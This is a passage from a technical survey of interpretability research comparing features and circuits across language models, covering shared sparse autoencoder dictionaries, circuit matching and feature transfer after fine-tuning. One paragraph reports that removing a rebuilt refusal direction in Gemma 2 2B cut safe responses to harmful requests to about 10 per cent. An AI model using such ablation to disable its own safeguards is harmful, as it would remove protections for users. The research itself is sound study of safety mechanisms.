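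They also found that the more often a latent was active in all three models, the more it contributed to reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Mahner and colleagues found no such relation in their 162 image models. Part of the 0.63 correlation is probably automatic, because a latent active on more patches has more chances to be active in all three models and also adds more to the average reconstruction.

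USAE does not force the encoders to choose the same latents for the same input. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds this constraint. It sums the models' scores for each latent and applies TopK to the sums, so every model must use the same *k* latents, although each keeps its own values for them. It also trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations. With DINO and the image and text encoders of CLIP, 84 per cent of SPARC's 8,192 latents were in use for all three, compared with 45 per cent for USAE. On a measure of how well the latents' concepts agreed, SPARC scored 0.80 and USAE 0.22.

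The constraint makes the models depend on one another, as in a crosscoder, because choosing the latents requires every model's scores. *SharedSAE* trained SPARC on its four language models and then selected latents for each model using only that model's scores. Average variance explained fell from 73 to 61 per cent, and Gemma's fell from 63 to 25 per cent.

### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE, from September 2026, selects the same latents for every model, as SPARC does, and can run on a single model, as USAE can. Its four models are Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, all pretrained versions with different tokenizers. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, 128 of them active at a time, and reads the residual stream at about 85 per cent of each model's depth. Training has six steps.

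1. **Align the text.** Where the tokenizers split a text differently, the aligner extends whichever model's window covers the least text until all four windows contain the same text, then takes each model's activation at the last token of its window. In 93 per cent of cases every window is a single token.
2. **Encode.** Each model's own encoder turns its activation into a score for every latent, with negative scores set to zero.
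3. **Vote.** The scores of each model, divided by their overall length, count as its votes. The votes are added up across models.
4. **Select.** TopK picks the 128 latents with the highest totals, and all four models use these latents with their original, undivided scores.
5. **Reconstruct.** Each decoder rebuilds its own model's activation from that model's code, and also from each of the other models' codes, after rescaling them to the right length.
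6. **Switch to one voter.** At random, half the time, a single model chooses the 128 latents for everyone.

The division in step 3 matters because typical activations in these models differ in length by a factor of up to about a thousand. Suppose there are two models, three latents and *k* = 2. Model A's scores are (3, 4, 0) and model B's are (4000, 0, 3000). The raw sum is (4003, 4, 3000), so the dictionary would keep latents 1 and 3 and drop latent 2, A's strongest. Dividing by the lengths, 5 and 5000, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The sum is now (1.4, 0.8, 0.6), so the dictionary keeps latents 1 and 2.

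The loss is the average error of the four self-reconstructions plus the average error of the twelve cross-reconstructions, where each error is ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²/‖*x*‖². A small extra term helps revive dead latents. The team tested each part by removing it in shorter runs with less data.

| Part removed | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Division of the votes | Gemma supplies 93% of the vote, and the other models' reconstructions get slightly worse |
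| Cross-reconstruction | Self-reconstruction barely changes, but one model's code explains only 4% of another's variance instead of 60% |
| Rescaling between models | Reconstruction becomes far worse than predicting the mean |
| Single-model voting | Gemma's reconstruction score falls from 0.73 to 0.16 when it selects latents alone |

The first fault would be easy to miss, because the training loss stays about the same.

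### What the four models agree on

When each model selects its own latents, SharedSAE explains 0.803 of the variance on average, compared with 0.831 for dictionaries trained separately on each model. When the reconstructions are put back into the models, next-token prediction scores 0.957 with the shared dictionary and 0.963 with the separate ones, on a scale where 0 means replacing every activation with the average one and 1 means leaving the model untouched. The benefit of sharing is a common numbering of latents across the models. It saves no parameters, since four encoders and four decoders take as much space as four dictionaries.

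To check whether the models really use the same latents, the team counts the tokens *nₘ* on which model *m*, choosing alone, selects a given latent. The effective number of models using that latent is

*N*eff = (Σ *nₘ*)² / Σ *nₘ*².

If all four models select the latent 100 times each, the measure is 400²/40,000 = 4. If the counts are 300, 100, 0 and 0, two models use the latent, but one uses it much more than the other, so the measure is only 400²/(90,000 + 10,000) = 1.6. The observed figure is about 3.9, but it was still at least 3.4 after the team shuffled latents among others of similar frequency. Like USAE's frequency measure, this measure also doesn't account for whether the models select the latent on the same tokens.

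Two stricter measures do take the tokens into account.

| Dictionary | Variance explained, one model selecting | Latents chosen by all four models, out of 128 | Median correlation of a latent's values between models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 59 | 0.785 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 50 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 49 | 0.00 |
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | 0.831 | – | 0.43 |

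We would expect about 3 common latents out of 128 by chance. The correlation of 0.785 is slightly higher than the 0.77 between the best-matched latents of two dictionaries trained on Qwen3 alone with different seeds.

The zeros for USAE and SPARC overstate how badly they fail. A core of about 7,600 SPARC latents agree well, but the median also includes thousands of rarely used latents that don't. The correlations for both methods also come from shorter training runs than their reconstruction scores do.

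Models that share a dictionary use the same feature numbering, but retraining the dictionary could change it. Three SharedSAE runs with different seeds had nearly the same reconstruction scores. They may still have learned different latents, because Ghosh and colleagues showed that reconstruction can settle long before latents do. The dictionary also has duplicates, including two latents for the word "United".

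### Do labels carry over?

If a latent means the same thing in every model, one label should be enough for all of them. Latent 8319 is a simple case where this works. In all four models, its 15 strongest activations are on the word "free" in the same 15 pieces of text.

For a broader test, *SharedSAE* sampled 100 latents and had a language model label them. An automatic evaluation called FADE scored the labels on measures including clarity, which is how specific and unambiguous a description is. Only 10.6 per cent of label-model pairs reached a clarity of 0.9. Separate dictionaries did no better, at 4 to 10 per cent, so sharing does not explain the low scores.

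About 17 per cent of the labels reached 0.9 in at least one model. Their average clarity across all four models was 0.85, which is good, but this average includes the model in which they reached 0.9. The evidence for transfer therefore comes from fewer than 20 of the sampled latents.

For 90 other latents, the team also wrote a separate label from each model's activating texts and compared the labels only afterwards. For 88 of the 90, all four labels described the same concept. This is a much better result, but the 90 were chosen largely because their values already correlated between models, so they show what the best entries are like rather than the typical ones. In the random sample, latent 17068 was labelled "marijuana or drug" from Gemma's examples and "food or drug-related terms" from OLMo's.

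Most of the 90 respond to words, phrases or grammar, and 15 respond to abstract topics or patterns of discourse. A targeted search for 13 kinds of concept found a few more abstract latents that work in all four models, including one that responds to praise in both English and French.

### Adding a model to a frozen dictionary

SharedSAE can add a model without changing the existing latents or labels, so the catalogue doesn't need retraining for every new release. The new model gets its own encoder and decoder, which learn to reconstruct its activations from the latents that the original models select. Half the time, the new model selects the latents alone, as in the original training.

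The researchers left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and then added the fourth. After less than an hour of training on one graphics processor, the shared dictionary explained 97 to 98 per cent as much of the added model's variance as that model's own separate dictionary did. Qwen3.5 2B, which uses a kind of attention that needs less compute in three of every four layers, reached 97 per cent. Without training in selecting latents on its own, it reached only about 43 per cent.

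The shared dictionary worked as well for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model, as the model's own dictionary (100.6 per cent). This was an easy case because the model's pretrained version was one of the original four. The shared dictionary worked equally well for Hunyuan 1.8B, whose developer had no model in the panel.

There are simpler ways to attach a model. To reuse good labels, *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) fits a linear map from a new model's activations to the space of a model whose dictionary is already labeled. It recommends orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best lines up two sets of points. Another method, used for the reference feature atlas, keeps the latents selected by the original models and trains only a new decoder. *SharedSAE* tested its own versions of both methods on its frozen dictionary, using a more flexible linear map than Procrustes.

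| What the new model learns | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3.5 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder and decoder | 98% | 97% |
| Decoder only | 80% | 88% |
| Linear map to and from Qwen3's space | 69% | 67% |

The figures are shares of the variance explained by the model's own dictionary. The linear map is better at finding concepts than its reconstruction suggests. With Gemma, its latents had a median correlation of 0.72 with those of the original models, compared with 0.785 for the full method.

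A frozen dictionary also cannot gain entries, so it has no latent for a feature that a new model has learned but none of the original models represent. A score of 97 per cent shows that such features account for little of the average variance, but the dictionary could still be missing a rare feature.

### One space for all the models

In all the joint dictionaries so far, a latent has the same index in every model but its own direction in each. Zhu and Luo (2026) object in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* that aligning only the indexes leaves each concept in its model's own space. Their dictionary has one decoder shared by all models, plus a private decoder for each model to capture what is specific to that model. A random projection first brings every model's activations to the same number of dimensions. For three image models,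 the shared decoder alone explained 54 per cent of the variance, and the shared and private decoders together explained 60 per cent. With a newly fitted linear map, the frozen shared decoder explained about half the variance of CLIP, which was not used in training.

Zhu and Luo compare the 54 per cent with 20 per cent for USAE and 41 per cent for SPARC, but the tests differ. USAE and SPARC had to reconstruct one model from another model's code, while the shared decoder used the model's own code. Zhu and Luo tested only image models. They also found that the division between shared and private parts depends heavily on one training setting.

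The Universal Activation Bus, which *One Adapter Pair per Model* introduced in August 2026, builds the common space before training the dictionary. It takes activations from halfway through each model and standardises them. Each model's own linear map, followed by a small network that all models share, then turns them into a vector of 3,072 numbers. A matching network and linear map convert the vector back into activations. Training rewards recovering a model's own activation, recovering the other models' activations, and placing vectors for the same text closer together than vectors for different texts. Adding a new model later requires training only its two linear maps.

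The nationality latent described earlier comes from a single sparse autoencoder trained on the shared vectors of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. On the same text, any two of these models have about 24 of their 32 active latents in common. This also holds for OLMo 2 7B, which was added afterwards. The strongest examples of latent 19353 overlap by 0.82 between models, compared with a median of 0.57 for the latents examined.

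The shared dictionary worsens prediction more than SharedSAE's does. Replacing a model's activation with the reconstruction raised its next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40, two to six times the increase from a separate dictionary of the same size. The paper also reports this as retaining 94 to 99 per cent of the separate dictionary's usefulness. That figure is high mainly because the scale starts from the loss with the activation set to zero, which is 4.5 to 8.7 higher than normal.

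### Which models were left out

The Bus team screened models before training. It fitted a linear map between each candidate's activations and those of Llama 3.2 3B, then measured how often the mapped activation for a text was closer to that text's true activation than to any other in a set of 4,096. Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo 2 scored 98.6 to 99.6 per cent. The team excluded Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Yi-1.5 6B and Apertus 8B, which scored 0.1 to 4.7 per cent. No model scored between 5 and 90 per cent, so any cut-off in that range would have selected the same models.

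More than half of the nine candidates in this comparison therefore failed. The paper claims a common interface only for "compatible" models, and its results support that. They do not show that language models in general share a space, because the main tests did not include the models most likely to contradict this. Ten more checkpoints with up to 14.8 billion parameters were later added successfully, but all belong to the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families. Several of the wider models also lost a lot of information when mapped into the 3,072-dimensional space and back. Qwen3 14B kept only 59 per cent of its variance.

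Failing the screen doesn't prove that a model has different features. Gemma 3 4B failed, but Gemma 3 1B works well in SharedSAE, including in a smaller test at half depth, where it reached 92 per cent of its own dictionary's score. The two models differ in size, so these results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a gap as wide as 5 to 98 per cent looks more like the effect of a technical obstacle, such as a few very large coordinates that spoil the linear map, than of a gradual difference in what models have learned.

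SharedSAE has not been tested on a comparable range of models. Its original four models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and it has been tested only on English text. It is unknown whether one dictionary could work for models hundreds of times larger.

### How much of the agreement is built in?

SharedSAE measures three kinds of agreement, and its training directly encourages two of them. The common vote makes the models use the same latents, and cross-reconstruction rewards similar values. Without cross-reconstruction, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

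The team acknowledges the problem and offers several replies. Its main measurements let each model select latents alone, without the common vote. The loss doesn't include labels, so training did not directly optimize for their transfer. New models can join after the dictionary is frozen, when the existing latents can no longer adjust to fit them. The agreement also persists on Wikipedia text that the dictionary never saw, with a median correlation of 0.72. Finally, a comparison that doesn't depend on selecting latents shows that the decoder directions are arranged more similarly between models than chance predicts, with an SVCCA score of 0.34 against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, though this is the weakest result.

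These replies make it unlikely that the correspondence is purely an artefact. But a new model's encoder is also trained to work with the latents selected by the original models, so even the frozen test favours agreement to some extent. An encoder can also detect the word "free" in any model's activation, whether or not the model uses that information. Adding an untrained network to the panel would therefore show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

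Tests of how latents affect the output show more directly how models use them, and the models agree less on these tests. The team gave each labelled latent one score for how well it reflects the input and another for its effect on the output. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. The team also added a latent's direction to each model and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most. The lists for two models typically overlapped by 19 per cent, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This somewhat understates the agreement, because matching latents can promote the same idea in different languages. For example, a latent for rock layers promotes "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words for the same idea in Qwen3.

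Steering with 12 shared latents made the intended concept more common in all four models, by similar amounts at a given strength. Latents for broad topics worked best. The one for rock layers worked in every model, and those for religion and war reporting worked in three. Latents for month names and citation years did not work in any model at any strength, even though they activate on the same kind of word in all four.

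## When do two models have the same circuit?

Two models can represent the same features but compute with them differently, so matching their features doesn't show whether they share a circuit, the set of connected components that carries out a task. Deciding whether two circuits are the same requires a criterion other than the positions of their components, such as "head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4". Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves a model's output unchanged, so after a second training run, any head in that layer could do the same job.

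### Five kinds of correspondence

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which circuits in two models might correspond. The idea comes from neuroscientists, who classify cells by function, timing, connections and gene expression. The table applies the axes to induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern in the text.

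| Axis | Question | Induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Do the components do the same job? | Yes. Heads that pass the same behavioural test appear in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | Do they form at the same point in training? | Largely, after about 2 to 5 billion tokens |
| Positional | Do they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth? | Relative depth is similar, but the head's number is arbitrary |
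| Relational | Do they connect to the same kinds of component? | Yes. They depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | Do they occupy a similar region of weight or activation space? | Open |

Trott holds that two circuits need to share only their function to count as a match, since different systems often do the same job in different ways. Agreement on the other axes makes the match more convincing, and disagreement shows how the two circuits differ.

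The configurational axis is the hardest to test because each model's space can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers can still measure how strongly one head reads what another writes, because the rotation cancels out of that calculation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports this measurement for Pythia models. Heads with the induction pattern read more strongly from earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. Olah and colleagues asked in 2020 for a matching pattern of weights between matching parts, and this result comes closer to that than a similarity in behaviour does.

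### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. If *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the attention that a head pays from token *i* to its predecessor, the head's score on a sentence of *n* tokens is

*R* = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1).

If a head puts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention on the preceding token in a four-token sentence, its score is the average, 0.8. Trott calculated this score for every head in nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, at 16 points in training, on sentences from ten English stories.

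In all four model sizes, the highest-scoring heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The top score's curve over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the top score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher value. The heads' positions were less consistent, and their relative depth was only loosely similar across sizes. In the 14M models, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed.

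The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise sharply at about the same time will correlate strongly. All the models also share a training set and a basic design. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that the heads affect each model's predictions in the same way.

### A stable algorithm with changing heads

Researchers have to find whole circuits before they can compare them. They run a model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. They then copy values from one run into the other, one connection at a time, and measure how much the output changes. The connections with the largest effect form the circuit. A circuit is faithful if the model still gives the right answer when every connection outside it carries values from the corrupted run.

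Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. One of their four tasks was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The IOI circuit has three steps.

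1. Induction heads, and in some models duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this information on, which steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

The name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens in every model size that learned the task. Individual heads then changed function. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. On another task, the main head, in layer 5, lost its function and a head in layer 11 took over.

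The algorithm stayed the same through these changes. For each step, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible and divided the resulting damage by the damage from disabling every component that could have affected the same target. The ratios were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step, with no dramatic shifts during training. Models of different sizes differed slightly. Pythia-160M, for example, did not use duplicate-token heads, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

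A list of a circuit's head numbers can go out of date within a single training run, while a description of the heads' roles stays accurate. Tigges and colleagues studied only one model family, on tasks simple enough for small models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### Comparisons between model families

Later comparisons between model families found partial agreement. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) were 52 to 82 per cent similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. The paper cautions that claiming universality would need much broader evidence. These percentages also need a baseline, because two searches in the same model can return quite different circuits.

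*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits were similar in size across the models, averaging 76 to 87 components, but they varied with different properties of the prompt. GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, and Pythia's on smaller changes of wording.

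Their method also identifies the part of an earlier component's output, called the signal, that makes each head attend where it does. When they gave the task in four languages, the circuits shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to the language. Two circuits can therefore have the same components in the same roles even when those components pass different information to each other.

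### One behaviour, many circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied how far two searches in one model can disagree. They used a copying task in which a five-token sequence appears, followed by a target token and ten others. The sequence then appears again, and the model must predict the target. They built the prompts from words in four frequency bands, from low to very high, plus a control that mixed the bands. In each of five Pythia models, they ran the search three times per condition, on fresh prompts, for a total of 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, deletes connections (edges) one at a time and keeps a deletion if the output barely changes.

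The table gives the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. If two circuits have ten edges each and share five, their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Edges found in all conditions: share in all three runs | Edges found in one condition: share in all three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
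| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 82% | 1% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 71% | 1% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 60% | 1% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 59% | 1% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 57% | 1% |

Circuits for rare and common words differed slightly more than circuits from repeated runs on one frequency band, but Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. The edges found for only one band almost never recurred, and on their own they produced no correct answers. When the researchers added them to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the band they came from.

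A likely cause is redundancy. If information can reach the output by two routes, the search can delete either one, and a small difference between prompts may decide which. The list of edges then changes even though the mechanism stays the same.

Requiring an edge to appear in every condition was too strict. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that met this requirement retained only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the difference in every model with more than 70M parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

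The same study also found that a common way of testing circuits, source-level testing, is too lenient. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components, and the circuit includes only one of these connections. A source-level test leaves all three intact, while an edge-level test leaves only the one in the circuit. Source-level testing raised the measured accuracy of the all-condition edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly perfect.

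To check that its methods could detect real specialisation, the team trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in all six models that used separate components for the two rules. Results for subject–verb agreement were similar to those for the copying task, but both tasks are simple and all the main models belong to the Pythia family.

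### One task, several mechanisms

Changing the form of a prompt, rather than the frequency of its words, can expose real differences between circuits. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with two or three people. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested it on related variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on each other's prompts. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

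In one task, the prompt lists objects and their boxes, such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and the model has to say what a given box contains. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran one circuit search in Llama on an equal mix of box-task and addition prompts. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as well as separate circuits did on their own tasks. But the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the separate box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit's scores alone would not reveal the mixture. To avoid this problem, Rai and colleagues group prompts by which connections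 matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group.

Edge overlap would have been a poor guide here as well. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one, and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. Checking whether a circuit still works on the other prompts is a better test of a shared mechanism than counting the edges it shares with their circuit.

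### The method and the size of the parts

The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two methods to six tasks in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. EAP-IG estimates the importance of every component from gradients, and RelP does so by tracing the output's score back through the layers. For the same task, circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A catalogue that mixed methods could therefore group circuits for different tasks together while listing circuits for the same task separately.

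Whether two models appear to have the same circuit also depends on the size of the parts being compared. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, circuits were consistent from one example to the next. In the median example, 89 per cent of the EAP-IG circuit's parts recurred in at least half the examples. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of the shared parts were MLP blocks, which many computations need. At this level, two models could easily appear to have the same circuit just because both rely on their MLP blocks.

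With individual neurons, the difference between a task's own circuit and another task's rose to 29 points, but the recurring share fell to 4 per cent. Li and Subramani also tried circuits of Gemma Scope latents in Gemma 2 2B, which were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. This is preliminary evidence from one model, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants to describe circuits using a catalogue's features.

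### Do families of circuits recur?

Two models can be compared by how tasks relate to one another in each, without matching individual heads. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, sorted 12 tasks into families in GPT-2 Small and then in Pythia-160M. For each task, they took 100 prompts with five paraphrases each and calculated the gradient, which gives the change in every weight that would most improve the answer. They averaged over paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording. They then found the few directions that account for most of the gradients' variation within each layer's heads or MLP, and measured how much two tasks share these directions.

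| | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Families | Number comparison, subject–verb agreement, factual recall, gendered pronouns | The same four, but naming a person's profession leaves the pronoun family |
| Highest similarity within families | About 0.6 | About 0.4 |
| Heads important for most tasks | Layers 0–2, with clear effects on all 12 tasks | Mostly layers 9–10, with almost no effects distinguishable from chance |
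| Number comparison | Two heads | Five heads and an MLP component |
| Factual recall | One or two heads | One head |
| IOI | Six heads with a clear effect | Two heads with no effect |

The tasks fall into almost the same groups across models, but many of the underlying mechanisms differ. The recurrence of the groups is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some groups contain only variants of a single task. Number comparison is one task in two wordings (years and prices), and subject–verb agreement is three versions of one task, so almost any sensible measure would group them in any model.

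Some of the differences may come from the method. Gradients were noisier in Pythia-160M, and Zhang and colleagues found no effect there for their IOI heads, even though Tigges and colleagues had shown a working IOI circuit in the same model. The labels for individual heads also depend on families researchers specify in advance, and on cut-offs. Lowering the cut-off for "universal" by 20 per cent relabelled 36 of GPT-2's 168 units.

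A component can also serve more than one family. In GPT-2 Small, the heads for subject–verb agreement improved the choice of gendered pronouns, a task for which the researchers found no dedicated heads. A catalogue would have to let one component appear in several circuits.

### What a circuit entry would have to record

A taxonomy entry needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the search and judge whether a new model has the circuit. Most of this information exists for only a few circuits, including the copying circuit in Pythia-1.4B.

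| Field | Example: copying in Pythia-1.4B | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and checkpoint | Pythia-1.4B, end of training | Heads can change jobs during training |
| Task and inputs | Predict the token that followed an earlier five-token sequence; lowercase English words in four frequency bands; corrupted prompts replace the repeated sequence with random words | A circuit may fail on another form of the task |
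| Parts and method | Edges between heads and MLP blocks; ACDC, with its deletion threshold | Different methods and parts give different circuits |
| Runs and core edges | Three runs in each of five conditions; edges found in at least three conditions | Edges from a single run may be accidental |
| Roles | Previous-token heads supply induction heads | Roles can carry over to another model, and head numbers cannot |
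| Tests passed | Core recovers nearly all of the circuit's accuracy in an edge-level test; removing the circuit leaves almost no correct answers | A lenient test can hide missing parts |
| Known limits | Circuits for common words reach 72% accuracy on rare ones; no test on other forms of prompt | Readers need to know where the description may stop holding |

If a circuit fails on some variants of its task, its entry should list those variants separately until someone shows that they share a mechanism. The entry could then include other models whose circuits perform the same function, and record each circuit's timing, position and connections so that readers can see when a match is only partial.

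The roles matter most when comparing models. A researcher can test a circuit directly on new prompts within one model, but can't run GPT-2's edges inside Gemma. The researcher has to find the heads that fill each role in Gemma, disable them, and check that the next step fails as it does in GPT-2. Tigges and colleagues used ratios to do this for IOI across sizes of Pythia, and the same ratios could be calculated for models from other families.

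## How should features be grouped into kinds?

A catalogue of features or circuits becomes a taxonomy when someone sorts the entries into kinds and can give a reason for the sorting. Neuronpedia is a catalogue, because it files millions of latents by model, layer and index, which doesn't show which latents belong together. A taxonomy should also let a researcher use a latent's kind to predict something about it that nobody has checked. In the same way, someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can expect it to be warm-blooded and to feed its young on milk.

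### Resemblance and descent

Biologists have classified organisms by overall resemblance and by descent. The first method counts the traits that two species share. The second groups species that share a more recent ancestor with each other than with anything outside the group. The two methods can produce different groups. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than like a bird, but it shares a more recent common ancestor with birds than with lizards.

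Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper do different jobs but have the same inherited arrangement of bones. Analogy is similarity that evolved separately in response to similar demands, as with the wings that keep birds and insects in the air. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, gives the example of eyes, which vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved independently.

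A fine-tuned model is the clearest case of descent in AI. Its training starts from the parent's weights, so it can have a feature because the parent had it. A distilled model learns to imitate another model's outputs, which passes on behaviour but not weights. Some models are both fine-tuned and distilled, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which started from the weights of a Llama model and learned from text that DeepSeek R1 had written. Separately trained models, such as Pythia and Mamba, share only their training text and the task of predicting it, so their shared features are at best analogous.

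Besides descent and demand, a shared design can also make models resemble each other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models using a score called CKA, which is 1 if two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. Trained models scored 0.612, while models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864. Some of the likeness between trained models may therefore come from their shared design.

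### Do dictionaries survive fine-tuning?

If fine-tuned models inherit features, a dictionary trained on the base model should still work on the fine-tuned one. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that it did for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024). On Mistral's chat version, the base model's dictionary explained 61 per cent of the variance, compared with 69 per cent for the chat version's own dictionary. These figures exclude a few very large activations, under 1 per cent of the total, which the base dictionary could not reconstruct. Training it on another 5 million tokens fixed this, while training a new dictionary took 800 million. Transfer failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually heavily in fine-tuning.

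Google DeepMind got similar results with Gemma 2 9B and suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features activate. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues tested this idea on six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in *Feature Drift* (2026). Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5 per cent, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3 per cent.

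However, the two models used the dictionary differently. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens where the base and chat activations clearly differed. On those tokens, only 10 to 50 per cent of the latents active in either model were active in both.

Earlier research found a direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues rebuilt this direction from the 64 base-dictionary latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model. Removing the rebuilt direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. They then chose 64 latents in the same way from the base model's activity. This set shared only 5 latents with the first, and the direction built from it had much less effect.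 The chat model seems to have put the base model's features to a new use.

This doesn't rule out that fine-tuning creates new features. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real one, and the base dictionary has no latents for new features.

Transfer also seems to get worse near the output. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that base dictionaries for Dream 7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, worked on its chat version except at the deepest layer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Qwen-Scope dictionary for the last layer of Qwen3 1.7B explained only 50 per cent of the variance in the chat version. The paper gives no figure for the base model on the same prompts, so fine-tuning may not account for all of that loss.

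How much fine-tuning changes a model's features also depends on the type of fine-tuning. According to *SAEPO* (2026), 94 to 97 per cent of the 1,000 latents most often active in Qwen3-1.7B-Base were still in the top 1,000 after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare base models with their tuned versions. Reinforcement learning produced few latents exclusive to either version, whereas supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) produced many. The result for supervised fine-tuning conflicts with Galichin and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mainly reuses old features. But crosscoder latents exclusive to one model are often hard to interpret, so some may not represent features that were actually gained or lost.

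Researchers already rely on inheritance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the base model of GPT-4o and used it to study fine-tuned versions. A catalogue could likewise list a base model's features for its descendants by default. Its maintainers would still need to check when each feature is active in a descendant, because fine-tuning often changes this.

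### Same pattern, different use

A catalogue that covers several model families has to deal mostly with analogous features, which can look alike without serving the same function. Fu and colleagues studied the vectors models use to represent the numbers 0 to 999. They found a pattern that repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every model they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and word vectors that predate the transformer. Even the frequencies of the numbers in ordinary text show this pattern.

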